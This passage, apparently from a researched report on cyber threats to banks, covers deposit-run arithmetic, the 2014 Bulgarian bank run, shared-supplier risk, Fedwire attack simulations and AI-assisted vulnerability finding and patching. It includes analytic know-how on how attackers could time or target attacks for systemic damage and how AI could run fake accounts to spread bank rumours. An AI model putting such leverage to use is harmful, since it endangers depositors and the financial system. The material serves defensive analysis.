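For the invented bank, that is 30 / (200 × 0.6), or 25 percent. Recalculating the outflows matches how the ratio works, but it assumes that the remaining depositors are no more nervous than before. If lenders have just withdrawn a quarter of the wholesale money, 40 percent may be too low an outflow rate for the rest. Holding the outflows fixed is a crude way to allow for that. If the IMF did so, more banks would probably fail the wholesale test. For household deposits, the two methods give nearly the same answer because the outflow rates are low.

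The IMF applied the formula to 88 large banks around the world (the chapter's main text says 80), mostly with data from September 2023. About 20 percent of the banks would fall below the required ratio if they lost 25 percent of their wholesale deposits, and about 60 percent would if they lost 25 percent of their retail deposits, which come from households and small businesses.

The retail result looks worse mainly because the rule is based on the expectation that few households will leave, so it requires few liquid assets against their deposits. If the invented bank's 200 came from households and counted at 5 percent, the bank would reach the limit after a withdrawal of about 16 percent instead of 25. But deposit insurance covers most households, which gives them less reason to run, so I put more weight on the 20 percent figure than on the 60 percent one.

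A bank that falls below 100 percent is also still far from running out of money. After losing a quarter of its wholesale deposits, the hypothetical bank has liquid assets of 80 left to meet further withdrawals. More worryingly, the banks most vulnerable to withdrawals also tended to have lower cybersecurity ratings.

A withdrawal of 25 percent is extreme but has a precedent. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day in March 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026). The cause was financial, not a cyberattack. *Tracing Bank Runs Real Time*, by Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, uses confidential payments data to follow the panic across the US banking system. Cipriani's presentation of the work counts runs on 22 banks within three business days, though many of the banks survived. A few large, uninsured depositors drove the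 runs, and those who left fastest moved their money to the largest banks. A PCBB newsletter for community banks (2026) also describes a study that traced the 2023 outflows to large uninsured deposits.

### Could the largest US banks survive?

Duffie and Younger examined 12 US financial institutions with at least $250 billion in assets each, using figures from the third quarter of 2018. Together, the institutions had more than $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits. Their liquid assets could cover 78 percent of those deposits. Their reserves, which are a bank's own deposits at the central bank and the only asset it can spend immediately, could cover about 25 percent.

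They then tested an average large commercial bank against three runs, each of which took the most money in the first days.

| Run | Share of wholesale deposits withdrawn over 30 days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The run the liquidity rule anticipates | about 24% | survives with ample liquidity |
| Adverse cyber run | 50% | survives with ample liquidity |
| Severe cyber run | 75% | moderate shortfalls |

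The shortfalls in the severe run arose because this kind of bank could not sell bonds as fast as customers withdrew. Its liquid assets were worth about 80 percent of its wholesale deposits, more than the 75 percent that customers withdrew. It could instead borrow against the bonds, from other investors or from the Federal Reserve. Duffie and Younger conclude that the banks could survive "even a relatively extreme cyber run".

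That is reassuring, but the data are eight years old and cover only the biggest banks. The paper calls its assumptions "crude and preliminary" and its scenarios illustrative. It also assumes that a bank's bond sales would not push down prices, which is doubtful if several banks have to sell at once. Younger worked for JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks in the sample.

The result is weaker for custody banks, which hold and administer securities for investors. Their liquid assets covered only about 50 percent of their wholesale deposits, and their reserves covered about 17 percent. If half of those deposits were withdrawn, the banks would use up nearly all their liquid assets.

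Fast withdrawals could be a problem even for the others. If the 12 institutions lost a quarter of their wholesale deposits on the first day, they would have no reserves left by that evening.

### The run on First Investment Bank

False messages can start a run even if nobody breaks into a bank's computers. The best-documented case is the June 2014 run on First Investment Bank, Bulgaria's third-largest bank. The interior minister said that people had sent text messages and emails to the media and other opinion leaders, claiming that two banks were unstable and advising depositors to withdraw their money. The Sofia Globe's report of his remarks (below) does not name the banks. Barbosa and colleagues attribute the run to false emails and social media rumours that First Investment Bank was short of cash.

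On Friday, June 27, customers withdrew 788 million leva (about €400 million), more than 10 percent of the bank's deposits. The bank closed to customers at 3 p.m. and promised to reopen on Monday, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian bank under assault in smear campaign issues assurances* (2014). According to the European Commission's *State aid SA.39854 (2014/N)* (2014), the bank paid out 1.42 billion leva between June 20 and July 3, or about 19 percent of its deposits at the end of 2013.

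The bank was profitable and had more liquid assets than the central bank required. The European Commission concluded that it could not have survived the shock otherwise. Over the weekend, Bulgaria requested a support scheme, the Commission approved it the same day, and the government placed 1.2 billion leva in the bank. By December 2015, the bank had repaid 775 million leva, including interest, according to BTA's *Fibank Repays Lv 775 Mln of Liquidity Support Money*.

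DW's *Bulgaria's banks defended* (2014) reported that the governor of Bulgaria's central bank blamed an organised attack using "an epidemic of rumors". Police arrested five people over the alleged plot, according to European Sources Online's *State aid*. But a week before the run, Corporate Commercial Bank, the country's fourth-largest, had run out of cash and stopped paying its customers. First Investment Bank was the only other large bank with Bulgarian owners, so depositors had an obvious reason to wonder whether it was next. In May 2008, without such a failure, rumours about First Investment Bank had caused only a run that quickly reversed.

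### What AI could add to a rumour

Adrian and colleagues warn that deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and AI-written disinformation could damage trust in banks and increase herding when markets are already under stress. They give no example of a run that AI caused. The Bulgarian case shows that ordinary text messages can start a run without AI, but AI could make such a campaign easier to conduct from abroad and its claims harder to disprove.

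A rumour's reach may matter more to an attacker than how alarming it sounds. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) studied Twitter during the 2023 runs. Heavy attention to a bank over the previous four hours predicted falls in its share price, especially when users shared the posts widely. Negative language did not predict larger falls. That test measured share prices, not withdrawals. AI could help an attacker spread a rumour by running hundreds of accounts that look like separate worried customers.

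I think a false message would be most dangerous alongside a real attack. A customer who sees a fake video of a bank's chief executive announcing a freeze on withdrawals can normally check by logging in. If the attacker has also taken down the bank's app, the customer can't check, and the outage makes the video more believable. An attacker who has stolen customers' contact details could also send them the video directly. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* says a bank can reassure customers more credibly if it can show that its access and transaction controls still work.

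AI might also speed up withdrawals, though this is still speculation. Bloomberg expects that AI tools may soon move customers' money between banks automatically. If many customers used similar tools, a single false signal could lead the tools to move a lot of deposits before anyone had checked it.

### What a central bank can and can't fix

The standard remedy for a run on a solvent bank is a loan from the central bank, secured by the solvent bank's own loans and bonds. The imaginary bank at the start of this reference failed only because it had to sell assets cheaply to raise $40 billion. If a central bank had lent it that money, it would still have all its capital.

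Emergency central bank lending has worked after a computer failure. In 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to deliver large quantities of securities it had promised, and the Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion. The Fed also supplied extra cash after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Duffie and Younger presume that it would do the same for banks with good collateral in an extreme cyber event.

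Banks don't always ask the Fed for emergency loans in time. They treat these loans as a last resort because of the cost, the collateral required and the stigma of borrowing. US law also sharply limits what securities dealers can borrow from a sister bank in an emergency, and the Fed can't rescue a single dealer, although it can open a lending programme for many.

Damaged records are harder to deal with. Before it lends, a central bank needs to know that the borrower is solvent, owns the collateral and hasn't already pledged it to someone else. If an attacker has altered the records, it may be impossible to establish any of this quickly. The bank itself may not know how much it owes each customer, and it needs backups rather than extra cash to find out. In 2019 Sheltered Harbor, a US industry scheme that protects copies of account data, covered about 70 percent of deposit accounts.

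A loan also does little good if the bank can't send payments, because the money stays in the bank's account at the central bank until the bank's systems work again. If the central bank's own payment system is down, the loan may not reach the bank at all.

For this reason Duffie and Younger propose an "emergency payment node", a bank that would stay dormant until a crisis and then process payments between banks, money market funds and other large financial firms. It would hold only deposits at the Federal Reserve, so customers would have little reason to fear for its solvency. It would be expensive to keep ready, and attackers could still try to break into it. Its safety could also worsen a run on ordinary banks by drawing money away from them, so Duffie and Younger suggest limiting opening balances, paying no interest and closing the node as soon as the incident is over.

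## How could one attack disrupt many institutions at once?

A cyberattack on one bank threatens the whole financial system only if it stops other firms from working or paying. That can happen because many firms run the same flawed software, because they depend on the same supplier, or because one firm's missed payments and hurried asset sales harm firms that were not attacked. The IMF's term "correlated failure" covers the first two causes, and economists usually call the third "contagion".

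Software faults, supplier outages and missed payments have disrupted several financial firms at once in the past decade, but none became a financial crisis. In most cases, service came back within days, the firms' records survived and central banks could help. An attack that removed those conditions could do far more damage.

### The same flaw at many firms

A flaw in widely used software gives attackers the same way into every firm that uses it. They still have to break into the firms one by one, but this takes less effort with AI. The ransomware group Cl0p attacked many organisations this way in 2023, without much help from AI, by exploiting a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit. According to Chang and colleagues, the group stole data from more than 2,000 organisations, including many financial firms, at an estimated total cost of over $10 billion. This is the closest precedent for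 the simultaneous attack that the IMF fears. But Cl0p stole data rather than shutting systems down, so the victims could keep making payments.

An attacker who gets into a software maker's update system can reach all its customers at once. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through an infected update to an accounting program and then across borders. Most of the disruption was at companies outside finance, which got through it by using up spare cash and drawing on credit lines at banks that were still working. If the malware had disabled the banks too, those companies would have lost their emergency credit.

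In July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with a faulty update. Some of them were at banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. The outage is good evidence of how fast a shared product can stop firms in many industries. A malicious update could probably do more harm, because in this case CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and was trying to fix it.

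### How much do banks share?

Barbosa and colleagues found that in June 2023, more than half of the technology suppliers to the largest global banks served at least two of those banks. The share was about 20 percent for major insurers and 25 percent for major asset managers. These figures rely on public supplier information, which may be incomplete.

They also count a supplier with two large banks as customers in the same way as a supplier with twenty. Chang and colleagues give more useful numbers for December 2024. They looked at the 100 largest US banks and the 100 largest other US financial firms, and found five services that each had links to at least 95 firms in both groups:

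- Microsoft Exchange Online, which handles email
- Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power
- Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic
- DigiCert, which issues the certificates that let a customer's browser check that it has reached the real bank

It is hard to tell how much a bank depends on a supplier just from knowing that it uses that supplier. One bank may use Amazon's cloud for a recruitment website, while another uses it for payments. Losing email would be a serious nuisance, but a bank can still send money without it.

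Chang and colleagues identified about 200 suppliers whose failure could cause losses at many firms. About 55 percent of them combined weak security with high exposure to attack, compared with 27 percent of the banks. These ratings rely mostly on what an outsider can observe, so they don't measure how quickly a supplier could recover.

The same researchers simulated attacks on suppliers 50,000 times. In one scenario, destructive malware at a cloud company hit as many as 90 of the 100 banks. The banks' median loss was $0.2 billion, and only one simulation in a thousand produced losses above $43.5 billion. The headline result is that catastrophic attacks could cost banks up to 66 times as much as a very bad year of routine incidents. That figure adds together the extreme losses from six separate scenarios, which would be very unlikely to happen in the same year. The cloud attack alone would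 cost about 13 times as much as a very bad year of routine incidents. However, the simulations leave out losses that spread from one financial firm to another.

Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, built an index of the US financial system's vulnerability from data on roughly 5,000 financial firms and suppliers. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple were among the suppliers that contributed most to it. They are also roughly the companies with the most known flaws in their products, no doubt partly because they make so many products.

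There is less evidence about AI suppliers. Adrian and colleagues warn that a small number of companies provide frontier models and critical cloud services, but they don't say how many banks rely on each one, and they say standard measures of this dependence are scarce. Counting AI companies alone could also make banks look more diversified than they are, because several of those companies rent computing from the same large cloud providers. Two banks with different AI suppliers may still depend on the same data centre.

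### When a supplier stops

In January 2023, an attack on the trading-software company ION forced several European and US banks and brokers to process trades by hand. Late that year, an attack on the cloud company Trellance disrupted 60 of the roughly 4,600 credit unions in the United States. Sixty small lenders make too few payments to leave the big banks short of cash.

The best evidence on how a supplier's outage spreads comes from *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023), which uses confidential payments data to study an attack that took a major technology supplier to US banks offline for several days. The paper omits the supplier's name and the date of the attack to protect the firms involved.

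Many of the supplier's customers normally used it to send money through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. On the first day, they sent 33 percent fewer payments than other banks, worth 46 percent less. They had enough money but had to switch to slower, more manual ways of sending it, and some staff first had to prove they had permission to do so.

Banks that had never used the supplier then received less money than they expected. Smaller ones tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest drew on their own reserves. The Fed also kept Fedwire open into the evening, which gave everyone time to catch up. These steps prevented a large fall in the banks' own payments that could have spread the shortage to more banks. Large banks coped better, according to the version Kotidis and Schreft published in 2025.

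The attack disrupted only 0.32 percent of all Fedwire payments on the first day, and would have disrupted 0.7 percent without the backup methods. Even the higher figure is small, because the supplier's customers sent a small share of all payments. Ten banks send about 60 percent of Fedwire payments, and the biggest US banks usually connect to the system directly. The outage is reassuring about attacks on suppliers to mid-sized banks, but it is much less informative about an attack that stops one of those ten.

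### When a financial firm can't pay

On November 8, 2023, ransomware hit the New York brokerage of China's ICBC, the world's largest bank, and locked the brokerage out of its own systems. The brokerage settles trades in Treasuries (US government bonds) for hedge funds and other investors. A messenger carried settlement data on a USB drive. Some trades failed to settle, and traders sent others through different firms, Fortune (2023) reported.

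The unsettled trades left the brokerage owing BNY Mellon $9 billion, according to Reuters' *ICBC hack led to unit temporarily owing BNY $9 billion* (2023). That was about 19 times the brokerage's net capital of $480.7 million, as reported in IT Brew's *Ransomware hits world's largest bank, raising concerns about security of financial sector* (2023). The brokerage repaid BNY with cash from its parent, ICBC.

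The NZ Herald reported that BNY asked for several extensions of Fedwire's hours so that trades could settle. BNY also disconnected the brokerage from its platform until an outside firm could vouch for the brokerage's safety. According to Finadium, the brokerage said it had cleared the Treasury trades made on November 8 and the next day's repo trades, which are short-term loans backed by bonds.

The attack on ICBC's US brokerage caused limited disruption to the Treasury market, according to *ICBC injects capital into US unit, seeks cyber review*. But the rescue depended on a very rich parent company and on BNY's own systems working. The article describes BNY as the only settlement agent for Treasuries. Traders could switch from ICBC's brokerage to a rival, but they would have had no alternative if the attackers had stopped BNY.

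Payment systems run by central banks are just as hard to replace. On February 27, 2025, a hardware fault stopped the European Central Bank's TARGET services for several hours. These services settle large payments and securities trades in euros. The delayed payments went through once the system was running again. The outage suggests that markets can manage a delay of hours when everyone expects the money to arrive that night or the next day.

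### Simulating an attack on a large bank

No cyberattack has yet stopped one of the largest US banks from sending payments for a whole day. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) simulates such an attack using real 2018 data from the Fedwire payment system. The five most active banks sent nearly half of the about $2.8 trillion that moved through Fedwire each day.

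For each day of the year, the researchers removed every payment that one of those five banks had sent. They left all other payments as they were, including those to the attacked bank. Fedwire credits the receiving bank's account automatically, so a bank with broken computers still collects money but can't pass it on. The researchers then calculated how much each of the other banks would have had in its Fed account that evening.

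They counted a bank as impaired if its balance fell below this threshold:

threshold = average balance over the previous 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the balance usually varies. Suppose a bank normally ends the day with $10 billion and its standard deviation is $1 billion, so its threshold is $8 billion. If it doesn't receive an expected $3 billion from the attacked bank, it ends the day with $7 billion and counts as impaired.

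On average, the attack impaired 6 percent of the other banks. These banks held 38 percent of all bank assets outside the attacked bank, because they were often very large. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), lowers that share to 31 percent. Both shares are high for an attack on a single bank, but an impaired bank has not failed. The impaired bank in the example still has $7 billion in cash.

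Some assumptions probably make the damage look worse than it would be. The attacked bank sends nothing, whereas the banks in the real case Kotidis and Schreft studied still sent about half the usual value of their payments. Nobody borrows to replace the missing money, and the Fed does nothing. Other assumptions make the damage look milder. The baseline scenario lasts only one day, and every other bank keeps paying as usual.

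Eisenbach and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each bank protects itself by stopping payments for the rest of the day once the gap between what it has sent and received exceeds its largest gap of 2018. The share of banks below the threshold hardly changes, but the missing payments grow to more than 2.5 times a day's US economic output. Banks move far more money each day than the economy produces, so in 2018 the missing payments would have been about $200 billion, or roughly 7 percent of a normal day's Fedwire payments.

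In another version, the attack hits a supplier that several large and medium-sized banks share, and 60 percent of bank assets end up impaired. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 38 percent because it includes the supplier's customers, which the researchers treat as impaired from the start.

On 23 of the 250 business days, attackers could have pushed one of the five giants below its threshold by stopping a well-chosen group of small US banks, averaging 24 banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets. Including small US branches of foreign banks, which often make very large payments for their size, raised the number of days to 180. Real attackers would struggle to choose so well because, unlike the researchers, they couldn't see everyone's payments. But small banks usually have weaker defences, and AI agents make it easier to attack two dozen of them at once.

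### What would have to be different

The damage depends most on how long an attack lasts. When Eisenbach and colleagues extended their simulated attack, the total shortage of cash grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. The Federal Reserve can lend on that scale, but only to borrowers with working systems and reliable records.

Damaged records would also make any outage longer. A bank can resume where it left off after a lost connection, but if it doubts its account balances, it can't safely pay anyone until it has checked them. Fedwire payments are final, so it can't send the money and correct mistakes later. Attackers can also stay hidden for months, so some of the bank's backups may contain the altered records by the time it notices.

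An attack on several big firms at once would remove the alternatives that limited the damage in 2023, when traders could avoid ICBC's brokerage by using its competitors. If a flaw in shared software had stopped those competitors too, or if nobody had known which of them were safe, many firms would have held on to their cash.

Attackers can also choose when to strike. In the simulation, an attack on one of the predictably busy days of the year did about 11 percent more damage than one on an average day, and an attack on the worst possible day did 63 percent more. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) studies how financial conditions affect cyber vulnerability, and Chang and colleagues summarise its finding as greater systemic damage when markets are strained. This matters in late 2026 because Vamvakidis and Wu see several existing weaknesses. For example, pension funds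 and insurers hold more assets that are hard to sell, and they increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so more of them might sell at the same time.

### From an outage to a fire sale

This scenario covers one week, and its events and numbers are invented. It starts with an attack on a cloud company that ten large banks use to send payments.

| Day | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
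| Monday | The ten banks can't send $100 billion that they owe to other firms. | Manual backups and longer hours for the payment system |
| Tuesday | Firms that expected the money run down their cash. Some delay their own payments. | Central bank loans to banks that are short of cash |
| Wednesday | The ten banks discover that the attackers also altered their records. Investment funds with money stuck there sell $20 billion of corporate bonds to repay their own investors. | Clean backup records, or emergency loans to the funds |
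| Thursday | Bond prices have fallen, and hedge funds that bought bonds with borrowed money have to sell too. | Central bank purchases of bonds |

The fire sale begins on Wednesday. Some of the usual buyers are among the ten banks and others are saving their cash, so this example assumes that every $10 billion of sales lowers prices by 1 percent. The investment funds' sales therefore lower prices by 2 percent.

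A group of hedge funds owns $100 billion of the same bonds, bought with $10 billion of their own money and $90 billion of loans. Their lenders let them hold bonds worth up to ten times their own money. The 2 percent fall costs them $2 billion. Their bonds are now worth $98 billion, of which only $8 billion is their own money, so they can hold only $80 billion of bonds. They must sell $18 billion, nearly as much as the investment funds sold, and this lowers prices by another 1.8 percent.

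The companies that issued the bonds are as able to repay them as they were on Monday. But every other holder of the bonds has lost money, including banks with no connection to the cloud company. Those with little capital may have to sell too. Baker and Lee find that loans would be the most exposed type of asset in the US system, partly because they are hard to sell quickly.

Several things have to go wrong in a row for this sequence to happen, and the authorities have a remedy for each. When the government bond market seized up in March 2020, for example, the Federal Reserve bought bonds on an enormous scale. The weak point is Wednesday, when extra cash could support bond prices but the ten banks still wouldn't know what they owed. In my invented week, a clean set of records that morning would probably do more good than another $100 billion of central bank loans.

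### Power, telephones and encryption

An attack on power or telecoms can stop payments even when banks keep running, because shops and companies also need electricity and data connections. A bank with its own generators may keep its ledger running through a power cut while its customers can't use their cards. Barbosa and colleagues add that serious attacks outside finance could leave companies unable to repay their loans, so a bank could lose money even if its own systems never failed.

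The attacks of September 11, 2001 damaged the buildings and communication systems of many banks in lower Manhattan. Coordination between banks broke down, which disrupted payments. Some banks kept receiving money they couldn't send on, which is the situation Eisenbach and colleagues simulated.

Banks also share a less visible dependency on a small number of encryption methods, which keep messages secret and prove who sent them. An attacker who found a practical way to break one of these methods could read confidential messages or forge payment instructions at many banks, even if the banks had no supplier in common. Replacing the broken method would also be harder than fixing an ordinary software flaw, because both ends of a connection have to switch together.

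Barbosa and colleagues warned in 2024 that quantum computers might eventually break the encryption that finance uses. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods at the start of December 2026 after unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

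## Can AI-assisted defence keep up?

The IMF's May article calls AI "a critical part of the solution", because defenders can use the same kinds of model as attackers to find flaws and catch intruders. So far, AI has helped defenders much more with finding flaws than with fixing them. By early November, the maintainers of open-source software had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Companies that scan and repair their own code seem to have done better. A bank can fix the programs it wrote itself, but it has to wait for others to fix the software it buys or downloads.

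### How banks use AI for defence

Adrian and colleagues list five defensive uses of AI in their June Note. Banks use AI to detect intrusions. It learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something unusual happens, such as when an accountant's login starts copying the customer database at three in the morning. This helps against intruders with stolen passwords.

Banks also use AI against payment fraud, account takeovers and dishonest staff. In May, Anthropic, which sells the Mythos Preview model, reported a single anecdote in which the model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The fraudster had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

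During an attack, AI can sort through alarms, cut infected machines off from the network and suggest which systems to restore first. It can also search code for flaws before release and turn technical data into risk reports for a bank's board and supervisors. Adrian and colleagues learned from the IMF's contacts with financial firms that such tools play a growing role, but give no figures for how well they work.

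### Hours to an exploit, days to a patch

After someone finds a flaw, someone else has to confirm that it is real, write a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything. Every organisation that uses the software then has to work out which of its machines run it, test the patch and install it. Many patches take effect only after a restart, and a bank usually waits for a quiet night or a weekend to restart its payment system.

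Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch and build an exploit. The times in this table are invented and start when the software's maker releases the patch.

| | Human attacker | Attacker with AI | Attacker and bank both with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has a working exploit after | 10 days | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Bank finds the affected machines in | 2 days | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Bank tests the patch for | 5 days | 5 days | 1 day |
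| Bank waits for a chance to restart for | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Bank has installed the patch after | 9 days | 9 days | about 3 days |
| Time exposed | none | 8.5 days | about 2.5 days |

The bank works at the same speed in the first two columns, but only the attacker with AI has time to break in. Giving the bank AI too removes most of its exposure. Most of the remaining exposure is the wait for a restart, which AI does little to shorten. A bank with duplicate systems could restart one while the other keeps running, but duplicates are expensive.

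In this example, if the exploit took one hour instead of 12, the bank would be exposed for only 11 more hours, whereas restarting a day sooner would shorten the exposure by 24 hours. Once exploits take hours, the length of the exposure depends mostly on how quickly the defender acts.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how network companies can provide temporary protection by adding firewall rules that block likely attacks before everyone has installed a patch. These rules may miss a form of the attack that nobody anticipated. A zero-day is even harder to defend against, because the attack may start before a patch exists.

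### Why defenders could still come out ahead

The IMF says attackers have the advantage because they can exploit a flaw faster than defenders can patch it. But defenders can start looking for flaws earlier. A software company can use a model to search a program before selling it, and any flaw fixed then won't need an emergency patch later. A bank can do the same with its own programs, whose code outsiders usually can't see.

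A fix in shared software can also protect many users at once. If 1,000 banks run the same program, its maker has to write the fix only once, while an attacker has to break into each bank separately. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get such fixes without doing anything.

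However, an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders missed or were slow to patch. Defenders will probably gain the advantage in the long run if a program has a well-funded maker and automatic updates, because each fix leaves attackers one fewer old flaw to find. Defenders of neglected software may never gain that advantage. Anthropic is optimistic about the long run, but it warns of an interim period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

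### Two ways to arm defenders

Project Glasswing had 12 founding partners, including Anthropic. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which let the partners and more than 40 other organisations use Mythos Preview for free. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so the $100 million in credits would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. The donations meant to help open-source maintainers respond total only $4 million. Partners can also spend credits on drafting fixes, but a maintainer still has to check each one. In June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

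OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted what the model would do for each user. On May 7, the day the IMF's article appeared, it opened a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a newly published flaw affects its website. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit but offers safer help, such as a program that checks which version of the software the bank is running. If the bank is a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes an exploit to try on a test copy of the site. GPT-5.5-Cyber can also run the exploit against a live system that the user has permission to attack.

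OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A person familiar with the model rated it roughly on par with Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). That rating is consistent with OpenAI's aim because GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview in tests. OpenAI's announcement gives no count of flaws found or fixed, so readers cannot use it to compare the programme's results with Glasswing's.

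The two approaches have since become more alike. Glasswing's members are moving to the least restricted of the three access levels in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 simulated attack tasks for ordinary users, 46 for users with the most basic defensive access and none for users at the middle level. A bank that wants to test its defences by attacking them will therefore usually need at least the middle level.

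### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to Anthropic figures quoted by The Hacker News in October. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found another 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But these figures count flaws found, which remain dangerous until they are fixed.

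Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks flaws in open-source code from discovery to patch. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
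| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 640 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 97. The number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled, even though the share patched doubled. At 97 a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch and some reports don't need one. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside security firm's review, and these may include false alarms. Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

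In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. Like early counts of time to exploit, this average is biased low because it excludes flaws that hadn't been patched yet. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

Human review before reporting is another bottleneck. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. This gets reports out faster but leaves more checking to the maintainers. The curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).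 Curl is an unusually well-checked program, so other projects may get more useful reports.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes among Anthropic's 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the count. The comparison is unfair because Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone who could fix them. The count of fixes is also probably too low. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, while the dashboard lists 629 patches and VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic.

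Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion, since its ledger and dashboard don't match. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has since published details of many flaws. Withholding such details at first is normal, because software companies usually allow 90 days for a fix before a flaw becomes public.

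Waiting is also risky, because an attacker could find the same flaws independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, and somebody else had presumably found many of these independently. So far, though, VulnCheck knows of only two of the 442 being used in attacks.

Companies can fix flaws faster when they own the code, because they don't have to contact a volunteer and wait for a reply. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, or about 700 a week. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about 23 a week of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. This is a rough comparison, since the two groups differ in size and the flaws may differ in difficulty.

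### What the large US banks found

JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access to Mythos Preview by May, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the work told Reuters that the model was finding several hundred to several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity.

Those ratings made the flaws look less dangerous than they were, because Mythos Preview was very good at combining minor flaws into a serious one. Suppose one flaw reveals employees' usernames, another allows unlimited guesses at their passwords, and a third lets any employee read an administrator's files. Together, they could let an outsider take over a system.

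An attack can combine three less serious flaws, and a bank that promptly fixes only its most serious ones could leave all three open for weeks. Banks therefore had to patch some flaws in days instead of weeks, and came under pressure to replace old software that its maker would soon stop supporting. Knowing how the flaws combine also helps defenders, because fixing one of the three can be enough to stop the attack.

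Reuters' sources expected that banks might have to take systems offline more often to install the fixes. A planned outage is much less disruptive than an attack if the bank can choose a quiet hour and warn its customers. The large banks also shared what they learned with smaller ones that lacked the money and computing power to use the model. Reuters does not report how many flaws the banks fixed, so its account is better evidence of their workload than of how much safer they became.

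Software makers have since added to that work. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing for some time. In September, Martin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of growing operational risks for organisations that fail to keep pace.

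More patches mean that software makers are fixing more flaws, but each patch protects a bank only after the bank installs it. A bank that could handle 20 urgent patches a month may fall behind if it gets 100, even if it installs each one as quickly as before.

### New weaknesses in the defences

The IMF expects banks to benefit from defensive AI only if they invest in "integration, governance, and human oversight". Integration means connecting the AI to the bank's code, activity logs and list of machines, and getting its findings to people who can act on them. Even specialists find this hard. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Reuters that his team spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos Preview before it started looking for flaws.

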